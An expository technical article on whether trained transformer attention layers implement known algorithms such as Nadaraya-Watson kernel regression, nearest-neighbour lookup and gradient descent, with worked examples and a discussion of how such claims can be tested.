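# Explaining transformer layers as known algorithms, and testing the explanations

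## What it means to call a transformer layer a known algorithm

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items and predicts, at each position, what comes next. Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on transformers. The designers choose the form of the computation, which is a stack of layers that multiply, add and average vectors. Training then sets the numbers in those layers, and nobody has to know what procedure the trained network carries out.

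Researchers have proposed that trained attention layers (the layers that combine information across positions) carry out methods that statisticians and numerical analysts have used for decades: kernel regression, nearest-neighbour lookup, gradient descent, least-squares solvers, and kernel principal component analysis (PCA). Some of these proposals have decent evidence in small models, but the kernel PCA proposal failed when other researchers checked it against trained weights. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because researchers use "performs" an algorithm to make claims of very different strength about attention.

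### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one; in the regression experiments described below it is a number or a short list of numbers. A linear map turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Writing h for the vector at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, a standard layer computes

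h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

The residual stream has no preferred coordinates. If you rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, the model behaves identically. So if a layer holds a textbook quantity, such as an estimated regression weight, the quantity need not be stored in a recognisable set of coordinates, and a researcher has to find the map that recovers it.

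Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three vectors per position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between one position's query and another position's key decides how much of the other position's value comes across. In softmax attention, the standard kind, the output at the position with query q is

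Σ_i a_i v_i, with a_i = exp(q·k_i/√m) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√m),

where m is the length of the key vectors. Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation:

Σ_i (q·k_i) v_i.

Suppose a query's dot products with two keys are 2 and 0, the keys' values are 10 and 4, and m = 1. Softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and an output of 9.28. Linear attention gives 2 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 20. A softmax output is a weighted average, so it stays between the smallest and largest values. The output of linear attention can fall outside that range, and doubling the query doubles it. Another learned matrix maps each head's output back into the residual stream, where the outputs of all the heads add up.

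Theorists like linear attention because it keeps the algebra manageable. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) describes dropping the softmax as its only departure from the standard layer. That change is large, so a theorem about linear attention needs further evidence before it applies to a softmax model.

The other half of a layer is the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, which treats each position separately:

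MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information while MLPs often transform features and retrieve stored facts. Many of the derivations in this literature concern attention alone. Elhage's group also studied models without MLPs, and counted their lack of progress on MLP layers as a major weakness of the work.

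### The regression test bed

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental set-up for studying in-context learning, which means predicting from examples in the input without changing the model's weights. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations translates the next French word. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, replaced the words with numbers. For each training sequence, they drew a random function f and random inputs, fed a transformer the sequence x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2) and so on, and trained it to output the value of f at every new x. The n example pairs (x_i, y_i) before a given input are the context, and that input is the query, x_q.

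In the main experiment, f was the linear function f(x) = w·x, with x and w both drawn from a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It trained from scratch for 500,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step.

Every sequence had its own weight vector w, so reusing one from training would not have helped much. Garg's group found that choosing the best of the 32 million training vectors for a new sequence would leave an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The trained model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples, because 20 noise-free equations determine 20 unknowns.

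The set-up is attractive because the best possible prediction from any context is known. For noise-free data of this kind, least squares gives that prediction. If the labels carry noise of variance σ², ridge regression with penalty σ² does. A researcher can compute it exactly, along with the prediction of every rival procedure, and compare them with the model's output. Nobody can compute the best possible prediction for the next word of an English sentence. The drawback is that the set-up is far removed from real language models, and Garg and colleagues left open to what extent large ones learn from examples in a comparable way.

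When they trained the same architecture on linear functions with only three non-zero weights, it did better than least squares and roughly matched Lasso, a regression method that favours sparse solutions (errors of 0.09 and 0.08 after ten examples). The procedure a model learns therefore depends on its training data, so no single algorithm describes what attention computes in this architecture. They also trained a model on random decision trees. With 100 examples its error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. This model was not using any of the tree-learning methods they compared it with, and a layer can be explained as a known algorithm only if someone already knows the algorithm.

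### The candidates

X is the matrix whose rows are the context inputs x_i, and y is the list of labels. The table gives each candidate's formula and its prediction for a context small enough to check by hand, with label 2 at x = 1, label 4 at x = 2, and a query at x_q = 3. The true function is y = 2x, so the correct prediction is 6.

| Candidate algorithm | Formula | Prediction at x_q = 3 |
|---|---|---|
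| Least squares | w = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy; predict w·x_q | 6 |
| Ridge regression | w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy; predict w·x_q | 5 (λ = 1) |
| Gradient descent | from w = 0, repeat w ← w − (η/n)Xᵀ(Xw − y); predict w·x_q | 3, 4.5, 5.25 after one, two, three steps (η = 0.2) |
| Nadaraya-Watson | Σ_i K(x_q, x_i) y_i / Σ_i K(x_q, x_i) | 3.64 (bandwidth 1) |
| k-nearest neighbours | mean label of the k closest x_i | 4 (k = 1), 3 (k = 2) |
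| Kernel ridge regression | solve (K + λI)w = y; predict Σ_i w_i K(x_q, x_i) | 1.19 (λ = 1, bandwidth 1) |

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest weight vector when several fit the data equally well. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity between two points. The table uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2b²), whose bandwidth b sets how fast similarity falls off with distance. In kernel ridge regression, K also stands for the Gram matrix, which contains the kernel values for all pairs of context inputs.

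The predictions range from 1.19 to 6, so one query can separate many of the candidates. Nadaraya-Watson and nearest neighbours average the labels, so they can never predict more than 4 here, even when the trend is clear. But algorithms with different names can make the same predictions. Kernel ridge regression with the plain product x·x′ as its kernel gives exactly 5, because it is then equivalent to ridge regression. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 reaches 6 in a single step, the same prediction as least squares. One of the simple baselines in the Garg experiments, which estimates w by averaging the products y_i x_i, is equivalent to one gradient step of size 1 from zero, and it did far worse than the 12-layer transformer.

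Two more candidates, principal component analysis (PCA) and kernel PCA, use no labels and make no predictions. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, which are the eigenvectors u of the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ, where x̄ is the mean. It then describes each point by its coordinates u·(x − x̄). Kernel PCA does the same in the feature space of a kernel, using the eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix K − JK − KJ + JKJ, where J is the n × n matrix with 1/n in every entry.

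### What a known algorithm would bring with it

If a layer runs a known algorithm, everything mathematicians have proved about that algorithm also applies to the layer, including the conditions under which it fails. For example, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard bounds on how many steps two algorithms need to get within an error ε of the least-squares solution. For gradient descent, the number of steps grows as κ log(1/ε). Here κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, and it is large when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. For Iterative Newton, which builds up the inverse of XᵀX by repeated multiplication, the number grows only as log κ + log log(1/ε). If κ is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, gradient descent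 needs about 14,000 steps and Iterative Newton about 10, ignoring constant factors.

If a 12-layer model takes one plain gradient step per layer, it should do badly on lopsided data, and if it runs Nadaraya-Watson regression instead, it should fail at extrapolation. Predictions like these, which can be made before running any tests, are most of the practical value of an algorithmic account and the easiest way to catch a wrong one. We can rely on them only if the layer does what the account claims.

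### Four claims that sound alike

Two sorting algorithms can take different steps to the same result, so the result alone doesn't show which one a program used. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, bubble sort passes through it repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Its memory holds 2, 3, 1, 4 after the first pass, then 2, 1, 3, 4, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort orders each half, which gives 2, 4, 1, 3, and then merges the halves into 1, 2, 3, 4. The algorithms also differ in how much work they do. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020) compares three sets of instructions that neural programs can use to sort lists correctly, with the number of steps growing as n³, n² and n log n. Sorting a shuffled list of 1,000 items by swapping only neighbours takes about 250,000 swaps on average, while merge sort needs roughly 10,000 comparisons.

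#### Rewriting

The weakest claim is an algebraic identity. The output of any correct sorting program equals the input list multiplied by a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that reorders it, whether the program uses bubble sort, uses merge sort or tries every order until one works. Similarly, softmax attention has the form of a Nadaraya-Watson estimator with values in place of labels. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) devotes a section to this familiar correspondence, which holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

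To refute a rewriting of a layer's formula, someone has to use algebra, either to exhibit weights for which the two sides differ or to identify a condition in the derivation that real layers do not meet. Rewritings can still be very useful. Elhage and colleagues made a head's structure much easier to see by multiplying its matrices together in pairs, but remarked that running attention in that form would be horribly inefficient. The rewritten formula was equivalent to the original, but it plainly did not describe the steps the computer carried out.

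An identity of this kind does not specify what each term in the classical formula represents. For an attention layer to run Nadaraya-Watson regression on a context, the values would have to carry the labels y_i, and the query-key products would have to track the distance between x_q and each x_i. The identity does not show whether any weights meet these conditions.

#### Construction

A construction is a set of weights, chosen by hand, with which a transformer provably runs the algorithm. The standard example comes from von Oswald and colleagues, who gave weights for a single head of linear attention that change every token exactly as one step of gradient descent would. An error in the proof refutes a construction, as does a run in which the chosen weights give a different output.

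Proving that a transformer can implement an algorithm doesn't show that a trained transformer uses it, just as writing merge sort in Python doesn't show which sorting method another Python program uses. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton's method in k layers plus a small constant number of extra layers. Constructions also exist for gradient descent, so the architecture can express both methods, but these proofs don't show what training produces. Von Oswald and colleagues raised this objection to a rival construction of gradient descent by Akyürek and colleagues, saying it was not clear that training finds weights that match it.

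#### Output match

Here the claim is that a trained model's predictions are nearly the same as the candidate algorithm's. Any input on which the two clearly differ refutes it, at least for inputs of that sort. Garg's group tested nearest-neighbour lookup by placing all the context inputs in one orthant (a region where each coordinate keeps a fixed sign), so that the query almost always fell in another. This should make a nearest-neighbour method much less accurate, but the model's error after 40 examples was 0.004, close to that of least squares. When they tripled the size of the inputs, the same error rose to 0.58, while that of least squares stays at zero. The model matched least squares on data like its training data and stopped matching it elsewhere, so a claim that outputs match should include the range of inputs on which they do.

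How one measures the match also matters. If the right answer is 6, predictions of 5 and 7 have the same squared error, so two methods can have identical error curves but make different predictions. Garg and colleagues also computed how the model's prediction changed as the query moved. The direction of fastest change lined up almost perfectly with the weight vector that least squares would infer, even with too few examples to determine w. Fu's group compared two methods by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists of signed errors along a sequence. This measure would distinguish the 5 from the 7, but it ignores size, so errors ten times larger in the same proportions would still count as a perfect match.

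Even if a layer's outputs match an algorithm's perfectly, the layer may compute them by different steps. Gradient descent run for long enough, Newton's method and direct inversion of XᵀX all reach the same least-squares solution, just as both sorting programs return 1, 2, 3, 4.

#### Step match

The strongest of the four claims is that the trained model also computes the algorithm's intermediate quantities and uses them. For the sorting program, this means finding 2, 4, 1, 3 in memory halfway through and showing that the rest of the run depends on it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) warns against "just-so" stories with no tie to a model's inner workings, and makes the test precise with an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces some internal values with those from a run on a different input, and checks whether the output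 changes as the algorithm predicts.

The small regression problem gives an example of such a prediction. With η = 0.2, gradient descent reaches w = 1 after one step and w = 1.5 after two, so it predicts 4.5. In a second context with all the labels tripled, the first step gives w = 3. If we substitute this value into the original run after its first step, the second step, which still uses the original data, gives w = 2.5, and the prediction becomes 7.5. If a two-layer model takes one such gradient step per layer, the same swap between its layers must change its output from 4.5 to 7.5. If the swap gives any other output, the step match fails, even if the output match was good.

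A quantity can be readable from a model's activations yet play no part in its answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore distinguishes probing, which fits a map from activations to the quantity of interest, from intervention, which establishes that the representation is involved in the behaviour. Even a successful swap can leave the explanation incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can capture one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

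A claim that a layer implements a known algorithm must also specify which steps count. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry out the solution. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the middle level with the choice between bubble sort, merge sort and quick sort. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), much of the confusion over whether networks trained on the same arithmetic task learn the same solution comes from comparing them at different levels. The levels also overlap. Geiger and colleagues show that one can abstract bubble sort into a model that requires only that the list be in order, which describes merge sort equally well. Saying that the layers' steps match an algorithm's therefore means little until one names the intermediate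 quantities that the layers must contain.

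## Attention as kernel regression and nearest-neighbour lookup

*An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2020) introduces attention through the 1964 Nadaraya-Watson estimator and describes attention as a generalisation in which the network also learns the weighting function. A statistician picks a function that decreases with distance, but a trained head may have learned one that doesn't. Calling attention kernel regression would then mean little more than that it takes weighted averages, so we need to know how the weights depend on distance.

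### From dot products to distances

Softmax attention compares a query with a key through their dot product, and a Gaussian kernel compares two points through their distance. Expanding the squared distance connects the two:

‖q − k_i‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k_i‖² − 2 q·k_i.

Solving for q·k_i, dividing by √m (where m is the length of the key vectors) and taking exponentials gives

exp(q·k_i/√m) = exp(‖q‖²/2√m) × exp(‖k_i‖²/2√m) × exp(−‖q − k_i‖²/2√m).

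The factor containing the query norm is the same for every key, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The other two factors stay:

a_i ∝ exp(‖k_i‖²/2√m) × exp(−‖q − k_i‖²/2√m).

The last factor is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth b, where b² = √m. The factor before it depends on the key's norm and does not cancel. In *Supervised learning pays attention*, Craig and Tibshirani (2025) work through the same algebra for a simplified form of attention and conclude that the attention weights and Gaussian kernel weights agree if all the points have equal norm and the temperature (the number that divides the dot products, here √m) equals b². If the keys have different norms, the head multiplies the Gaussian kernel by a factor that increases with the key's norm.

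The bonus for keys with large norms can change the output substantially. Suppose three one-dimensional keys at 0.5, 1 and 2 have values 10, 20 and 40, with the query at 0 and a temperature of 1. All three dot products are zero, so attention weights the keys equally and returns 23.3, while a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 returns 16.2. Moving the query and all the keys one unit to the right leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the Gaussian prediction is still 16.2. The attention output rises to 31.2, with 63% of the weight on the key farthest from the query.

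A network can get rid of the bonus by giving all its keys the same length. It can also correct for it. If every key carries an extra coordinate equal to −‖k_i‖²/2 and every query an extra coordinate equal to 1, the dot product becomes

q·k_i − ‖k_i‖²/2 = ‖q‖²/2 − ‖q − k_i‖²/2,

and the remaining norm is the query's, which cancels. An MLP in an earlier layer could compute such a coordinate, at least approximately. Anyone who claims that a trained head is a Gaussian Nadaraya-Watson estimator should therefore report how much its key norms vary and, if they vary a lot, show what offsets them.

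The implied bandwidth is the fourth root of m. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result for queries and keys of unit length. For m = 64, the bandwidth is about 2.8, which is very wide for unit vectors because they are never more than 2 apart. A key identical to the query gets only 1.28 times the weight of a key pointing the opposite way, so sharp attention requires longer vectors. If all keys have the same length, the bandwidth between the directions of query and key is the square root of √m/(‖q‖‖k‖), which is about 0.35 when m = 64 and both vectors have length 8. A long query therefore gives narrower attention than a short one in the same head.

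The figure of 2.8 also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling every key and halving every query changes all the distances in key space but leaves the attention weights the same. Measuring how selective a head is therefore requires expressing its bandwidth in the units of the inputs.

Transformers further complicate the comparison by computing queries and keys with different matrices, q = W_Q x and k = W_K x′. A classical kernel treats its two arguments alike, and no point is more similar to x than x itself. A head with W_Q = −W_K gives large weights to the inputs least like the query. The algebra above still holds, but a key near the query no longer comes from a similar input.

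The attention weights depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. If that matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the head is equivalent to one that uses a single shared map for queries and keys. Distance in key space then reflects distance between inputs, possibly stretched along some directions. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the matrix has these properties. Santos's group instead worked with Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant that uses the same vector as query and key.

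### Bandwidth and the nearest-neighbour limit

Suppose the key norms are equal or the network has corrected for them. The table uses the three keys from before, with the query back at 0.

| Bandwidth | Weights on the keys at 0.5, 1 and 2 | Prediction | Effective neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.25 | 21.0 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.54, 0.37, 0.08 | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

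If two keys lie at distances u and v from the query, with u smaller, the ratio of their weights is exp((v² − u²)/2b²). This ratio grows without limit as the bandwidth b shrinks, so the nearest key's weight approaches 1. The Nadaraya-Watson formula therefore approaches single nearest-neighbour lookup as b shrinks, and the plain average of all the labels (23.3 here) as b grows. Whether a given head "does regression" or "does lookup" depends only on b.

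The last column of the table, 1/Σ_i a_i², is a convenient way to measure that number on a trained head. It equals k when k keys share the weight equally and the rest have none, and it can be computed from the attention weights alone.

One context length is not enough, because a fixed bandwidth and a fixed number of neighbours can give the same value there. If we lengthen the context with examples from the same distribution, the count grows in proportion to n for a fixed bandwidth and stays put for k-nearest neighbours. The best statistical rule lies in between. In d dimensions, a window of radius b contains roughly nb^d examples, so averaging them leaves noise of variance about σ²/(nb^d). If the function's slope is at most L, the squared bias from using distant labels is at most about L²b². Minimising the sum gives

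b ∝ (σ²/(nL²))^(1/(d+2)).

In two dimensions, a context 16 times as long calls for half the bandwidth and four times as many neighbours.

A head with fixed weights has no obvious way to narrow its kernel as the context grows, unless earlier layers rescale the queries or keys. If one key's score exceeds all the others by 5, it gets 60% of the softmax weight among 100 other keys, but only 1.5% among 10,000. Santos and colleagues call this problem attention dispersion and point to recent work that adapts the bandwidth to the sequence length.

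### Kernels with an edge

Dispersion happens because the exponential never reaches zero. Some variants of attention replace it with a function that does. Sparsemax, for example, uses the weights

a_i = [q·k_i/γ − τ]₊,

where [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero, γ is the temperature, and the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. For vectors of unit length, q·k_i equals 1 − ‖q − k_i‖²/2. Substituting this in gives

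a_i ∝ [1 − ‖q − k_i‖²/b²]₊, with b² = 2 − 2γτ.

Statisticians know this as the Epanechnikov kernel. Its bandwidth is not fixed, because τ depends on all the keys in the context.

With γ = 1 and three unit-length keys at the same distances as before (0.5, 1 and 2), softmax again predicts 16.2. Sparsemax gives the keys weights of 0.69, 0.31 and exactly 0, and predicts 13.1. Its bandwidth is 1.27, so the farthest key is outside the window.

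Santos's group extended the correspondence to a family of such functions called entmax, whose kernels are powers of the Epanechnikov kernel. Squaring the kernel gives 1.5-entmax, cubing it gives 4/3-entmax, and the limit as the power goes to infinity is softmax. Keeping only the k largest scores before applying softmax is Gaussian kernel regression restricted to the k nearest neighbours. If those k neighbours get equal weights, it is standard k-nearest-neighbour averaging.

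These results all rewrite formulas other than standard softmax. The group also trained Memory Mosaics models with the sparse kernels and reported competitive results on simple language modelling, in-context learning and sequences longer than those in training. Since the architecture computes a Nadaraya-Watson estimate by design, its success is evidence that kernel regression works as a component, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary transformer learns to do the same.

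### What to test in a particular model

The algebra holds for any weights, so saying that a particular head solves the regression tasks by Nadaraya-Watson estimation adds several claims that could be wrong.

The keys must encode the inputs x_i so that attention falls with distance from x_q. To test this, one can plot the attention weights against distance over many contexts, or shift all the inputs and the query by the same amount and check that the weights stay the same. The shifted values should stay within the range of the training data, since few models behave well far outside it.

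The values must encode the labels. Nadaraya-Watson predictions are linear in the labels, so raising label i by δ should raise the prediction by a_iδ without changing the attention weights. Any other response counts against the claim. In the example with bandwidth 1, raising the middle label from 20 to 30 should move the prediction from 16.2 to 20.0.

Garg and colleagues present x_i and y_i as separate tokens, but a head takes its key and its value from the same position. An earlier layer would therefore have to copy each input to its label's position before any head could run the estimator. Most theorists avoid this by putting each pair into a single token, so their results don't cover the copying step.

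Even a head that meets both conditions can predict badly if its bandwidth is wrong for the task. For synthetic data, one can compute the bandwidth that minimises the error and compare it with the head's. A better test is to retrain the model on steeper functions and check whether the kernel narrows, as the formula for b requires.

### What a single head learns

In *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) worked out which bandwidth a single softmax head should learn. They put each pair (x_i, y_i) into one token, set the value weights by hand so that the head averages labels, and restricted the queries and keys to the inputs. The head learns only a matrix M, and weights each label in proportion to exp(x_iᵀM x_q). For inputs on a sphere, which all have the same norm, they showed that minimising the training loss amounts to choosing the bandwidth of a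 Nadaraya-Watson estimator.

The best head has a narrower window when the training functions are steeper, and a wider one when the labels are noisier. Steepness means the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that the function's values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. If all the training functions are constant, the best M is zero and the head averages every label. If they change abruptly from one region to the next, the head should attend only to the nearest example. The window's width can also depend on direction. For linear functions that vary only within a low-dimensional subspace, the optimal M gives no weight to directions outside it.

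This kind of adaptation needs the softmax. In linear attention, multiplying M by 10 multiplies every weight by 10 and leaves their proportions unchanged, so there is no window to adjust. Collins and colleagues proved that even the best linear attention has a higher error on these tasks than a trained softmax head. They also proved that a head does worse when the steepness of the functions changes between training and testing, even if nothing else does, as expected if the head has learned a bandwidth.

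The theorems describe the minimum of the loss and do not establish whether gradient descent reaches it, though simulations agreed with the theory. These results are good evidence that training picks a suitable bandwidth, but they provide no evidence for the claims about keys and values, which the analysis assumed.

Gradient descent reaches the nearest-neighbour end of the scale in at least one case. Wu and Cao (2026) report in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* that Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that it trains a single softmax layer to return the label of the closest example. During training, the factor multiplying the dot products grows without limit, so the bandwidth shrinks to zero. The proof assumes a fixed value matrix and a starting point at which the layer already pays little attention to the query's own token.

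A somewhat wider bandwidth does not give a vote among the three or five nearest neighbours, because k-nearest-neighbour voting gives equal weight to the chosen neighbours and none to the rest, whatever their distances. Wu and Cao proved that no one-layer transformer of this kind can compute this vote in a single pass for odd k of 3 or more, with labels of +1 and −1 and at least two examples outside the chosen k. For any finite weights, the layer gets the vote wrong on some context with clearly separated distances.

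The case k = 3 illustrates their argument. The sign of the layer's output depends on a sum of the examples' labels, each multiplied by a strength that depends only on that example's own position and distance. If A, B and C are the three nearest examples, with A the closest, B and C together can outvote A, so their strengths must add up to more than A's. Suppose two other examples then move closer to the query than A, while A, B and C stay where they are. A is now the third nearest and can cast the deciding vote, while B and C no longer count. A's strength must therefore exceed the sum of theirs, or B and C could overturn the result. This contradicts the first condition, because the strengths of A, B and C have not changed.

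Wu and Cao got around this by letting the layer run several times, using chain-of-thought prediction, in which a model adds intermediate results to its own input before it answers. Each pass selects the nearest example not yet used, adds its label to a running total and records its position. The record lowers that example's score on later passes. If three examples have dot products of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 with the query, the first pass selects the example at 0.9. Its score then drops by 2 to −1.1, so the second pass selects the one at 0.7. Dot products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, so a penalty of 2 ensures that a used example never outscores an unused one. After k passes, the sign of the total gives the majority vote of the k nearest examples.

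They also proved that gradient descent finds this solution, under conditions that supply much of it. They set by hand and froze the value matrix, which copies labels and positions into the running record. The training target is the complete record after the first pass, so it includes both the nearest example's label and which example it was. Starting from zero, gradient descent learns how strongly to weight the dot products and how large the penalty should be. The weight grows without limit, and the ratio of the penalty to the weight approaches 2, as in the construction.

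In Wu and Cao's experiments, which used 20 examples in 10 dimensions and random starting weights, accuracy approached 100% for k = 1, 3 and 5. Models they trained to give the three- or five-neighbour answer in one pass did substantially worse. They also trained the value matrix along with the rest and found the same pattern, so freezing it seems to be mainly a convenience for the proof.

Wu and Cao's supervision is a stronger assumption. Collins's group trained heads to predict the true function and examined which estimator they learned. Wu and Cao used random labels unrelated to the inputs and trained the layer to output the first step of the nearest-neighbour procedure. Their result shows that the layer can learn the procedure when trained on that step, but a model trained only to predict labels well might learn something else.

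### Kernel regression in deeper models

With more layers, a transformer can compute the distances explicitly and does not need equal norms. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, constructed a five-layer network that reproduces the Gaussian Nadaraya-Watson estimator exactly. The first four layers calculate the squared distance from the query to each example, and a softmax head in the last layer turns these distances into weights and uses them to average the labels. The construction needs many attention heads, about nD per layer for n examples in D dimensions, and its first four layers use a different attention function from the standard softmax.

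This group also looked inside trained models, which few of the others did. They trained on 50,000 tasks, each a random smooth function evaluated at points drawn from a sphere. They then compared the last layer's attention weights with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, using 5,000 test contexts of each length.

| Examples in context | Mean correlation between attention and kernel |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 |
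| 8 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.67 |

Attention in these models clearly tends to fall with distance, but the correlations don't show that it falls like a Gaussian, because almost any decreasing function would correlate well with one. At distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, a straight line that drops to zero has a correlation of 0.96 with the group's kernel. The correlations also vary a good deal around their averages. With four examples, the correlation was positive in only 4,588 of the 5,000 contexts.

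The decline with longer contexts could mean that the models move away from kernel regression when they have more examples. It could also arise because the comparison kernel stayed the same at every length, whereas in the same paper's theory the bandwidth shrinks as the context grows, by about 40% between 4 and 32 examples for functions with a bounded slope on a sphere. Fitting the bandwidth separately at each length would help to distinguish these explanations, as would changing the labels to see whether the weights stay the same. Shen and colleagues also sorted the attention weights of one GPT-2 head on five sentences and saw a kernel-like curve, but any set of unequal weights slopes downwards once sorted.

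A well-trained model might also be able to extrapolate, which kernel averaging can't do. In the running example, every value is 20 times its key, so the right answer at 0 is 0, but kernel averaging can't predict less than 10. Local polynomial regression instead uses kernel weights to fit a line or curve around the query, and predicts the value of that line or curve at the query. Fitting a line gives exactly the right answer in the example. Nadaraya-Watson regression is the special case that fits a constant.

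Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, constructed a linear-attention transformer that approximates local polynomial regression. Three blocks compute the differences from the query and the kernel weights, further blocks build the polynomial terms, and the rest solve the weighted least-squares problem by gradient descent. The number of parameters grows as log n, whereas they estimate that the construction by Shen's group needs on the order of n parameters.

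Both groups also proved that, given enough training tasks, a transformer with the lowest possible training error predicts about as accurately as any method can. The constructed network is among the candidates that training could produce, so the one with the lowest training error fits the training tasks at least as well. The two networks need not use the same algorithm. Neither proof shows that gradient descent finds the network with the lowest training error, and Ching and colleagues treat that as a separate and difficult problem.

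They did train one 12-layer model on random functions of three variables, and compared it with a local cubic estimator whose bandwidth they chose by cross-validation. As the context grew from 15 to 35 examples, both errors fell at a similar rate, but the transformer's was lower. A model running the local cubic estimator would have had the same error, so this one was computing something else, perhaps using regularities in the random functions it was trained on.

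## Building weights that run gradient descent or least squares

Unlike kernel averaging, gradient descent on a linear function can extrapolate a trend. A single head of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent.

### Layers as gradient steps

Starting from w = 0, one gradient step gives w = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i. The prediction for the query is therefore

w·x_q = (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q).

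Apart from the constant η/n, this is linear attention with the inputs x_i as keys, the labels y_i as values and x_q as the query. Von Oswald and colleagues turned this rewriting into a construction by finding weight matrices that produce these keys, values and queries from the tokens.

Each context token is a pair (x_i, y_i), and the query token is (x_q, 0). The query and key matrices keep the input part of a token and set the label part to zero. The value matrix keeps the label and flips its sign, and the output matrix multiplies by η/n. Because a layer adds its output to each token, the inputs stay as they were and the labels change to

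y_j ← y_j − (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j).

The subtracted term is the updated weight vector's prediction at x_j. The label slot of a context token now holds the residual, which is the label minus this prediction. The query's label slot started at 0, so it now holds the negative of the prediction.

The gradient depends only on the inputs and the current residuals. A second layer with the same matrices can therefore treat the residuals as new labels, start again from zero, and take the second step. K such layers take K steps of gradient descent. The table follows the earlier example (label 2 at x = 1, label 4 at x = 2, query at 3, η = 0.2).

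| | Slot at x = 1 | Slot at x = 2 | Query's slot | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

From the second layer on, attention has to exclude the query token because its label slot is no longer zero. If the query counted as a third example, the second layer would predict 1.8 instead of 4.5. Von Oswald's group therefore left the query token out of the keys and values.

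These tokens do not contain the weight vector w itself, so a test for a step match has to change w by editing every slot that depends on it. To replace w = 1 with w = 3 after the first step, a researcher must write −1, −2 and −9 into the three slots. The second layer then predicts 7.5, as gradient descent would. Changing only the query's slot to −9 gives 10.5, because the other two tokens still hold residuals for w = 1. A researcher who made only that change would wrongly conclude that the model does not run gradient descent.

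### GD++

The same head can also change the inputs. In a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, the value matrix passes on the inputs as well as the labels, and each layer makes the additional update

x_j ← x_j − γ XᵀX x_j,

where γ is a small positive number. The update shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which lowers the condition number κ and so speeds up gradient descent. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ, the inputs shrink by a factor of 1 − γλ and the eigenvalue becomes λ(1 − γλ)². If the eigenvalues are 8 and 1 and γ is 0.08, they become 1.04 and 0.85, so κ falls from 8 to 1.2. A single learning rate then suits both directions. The gain starts with the second step, because a layer updates labels and inputs at the same time.

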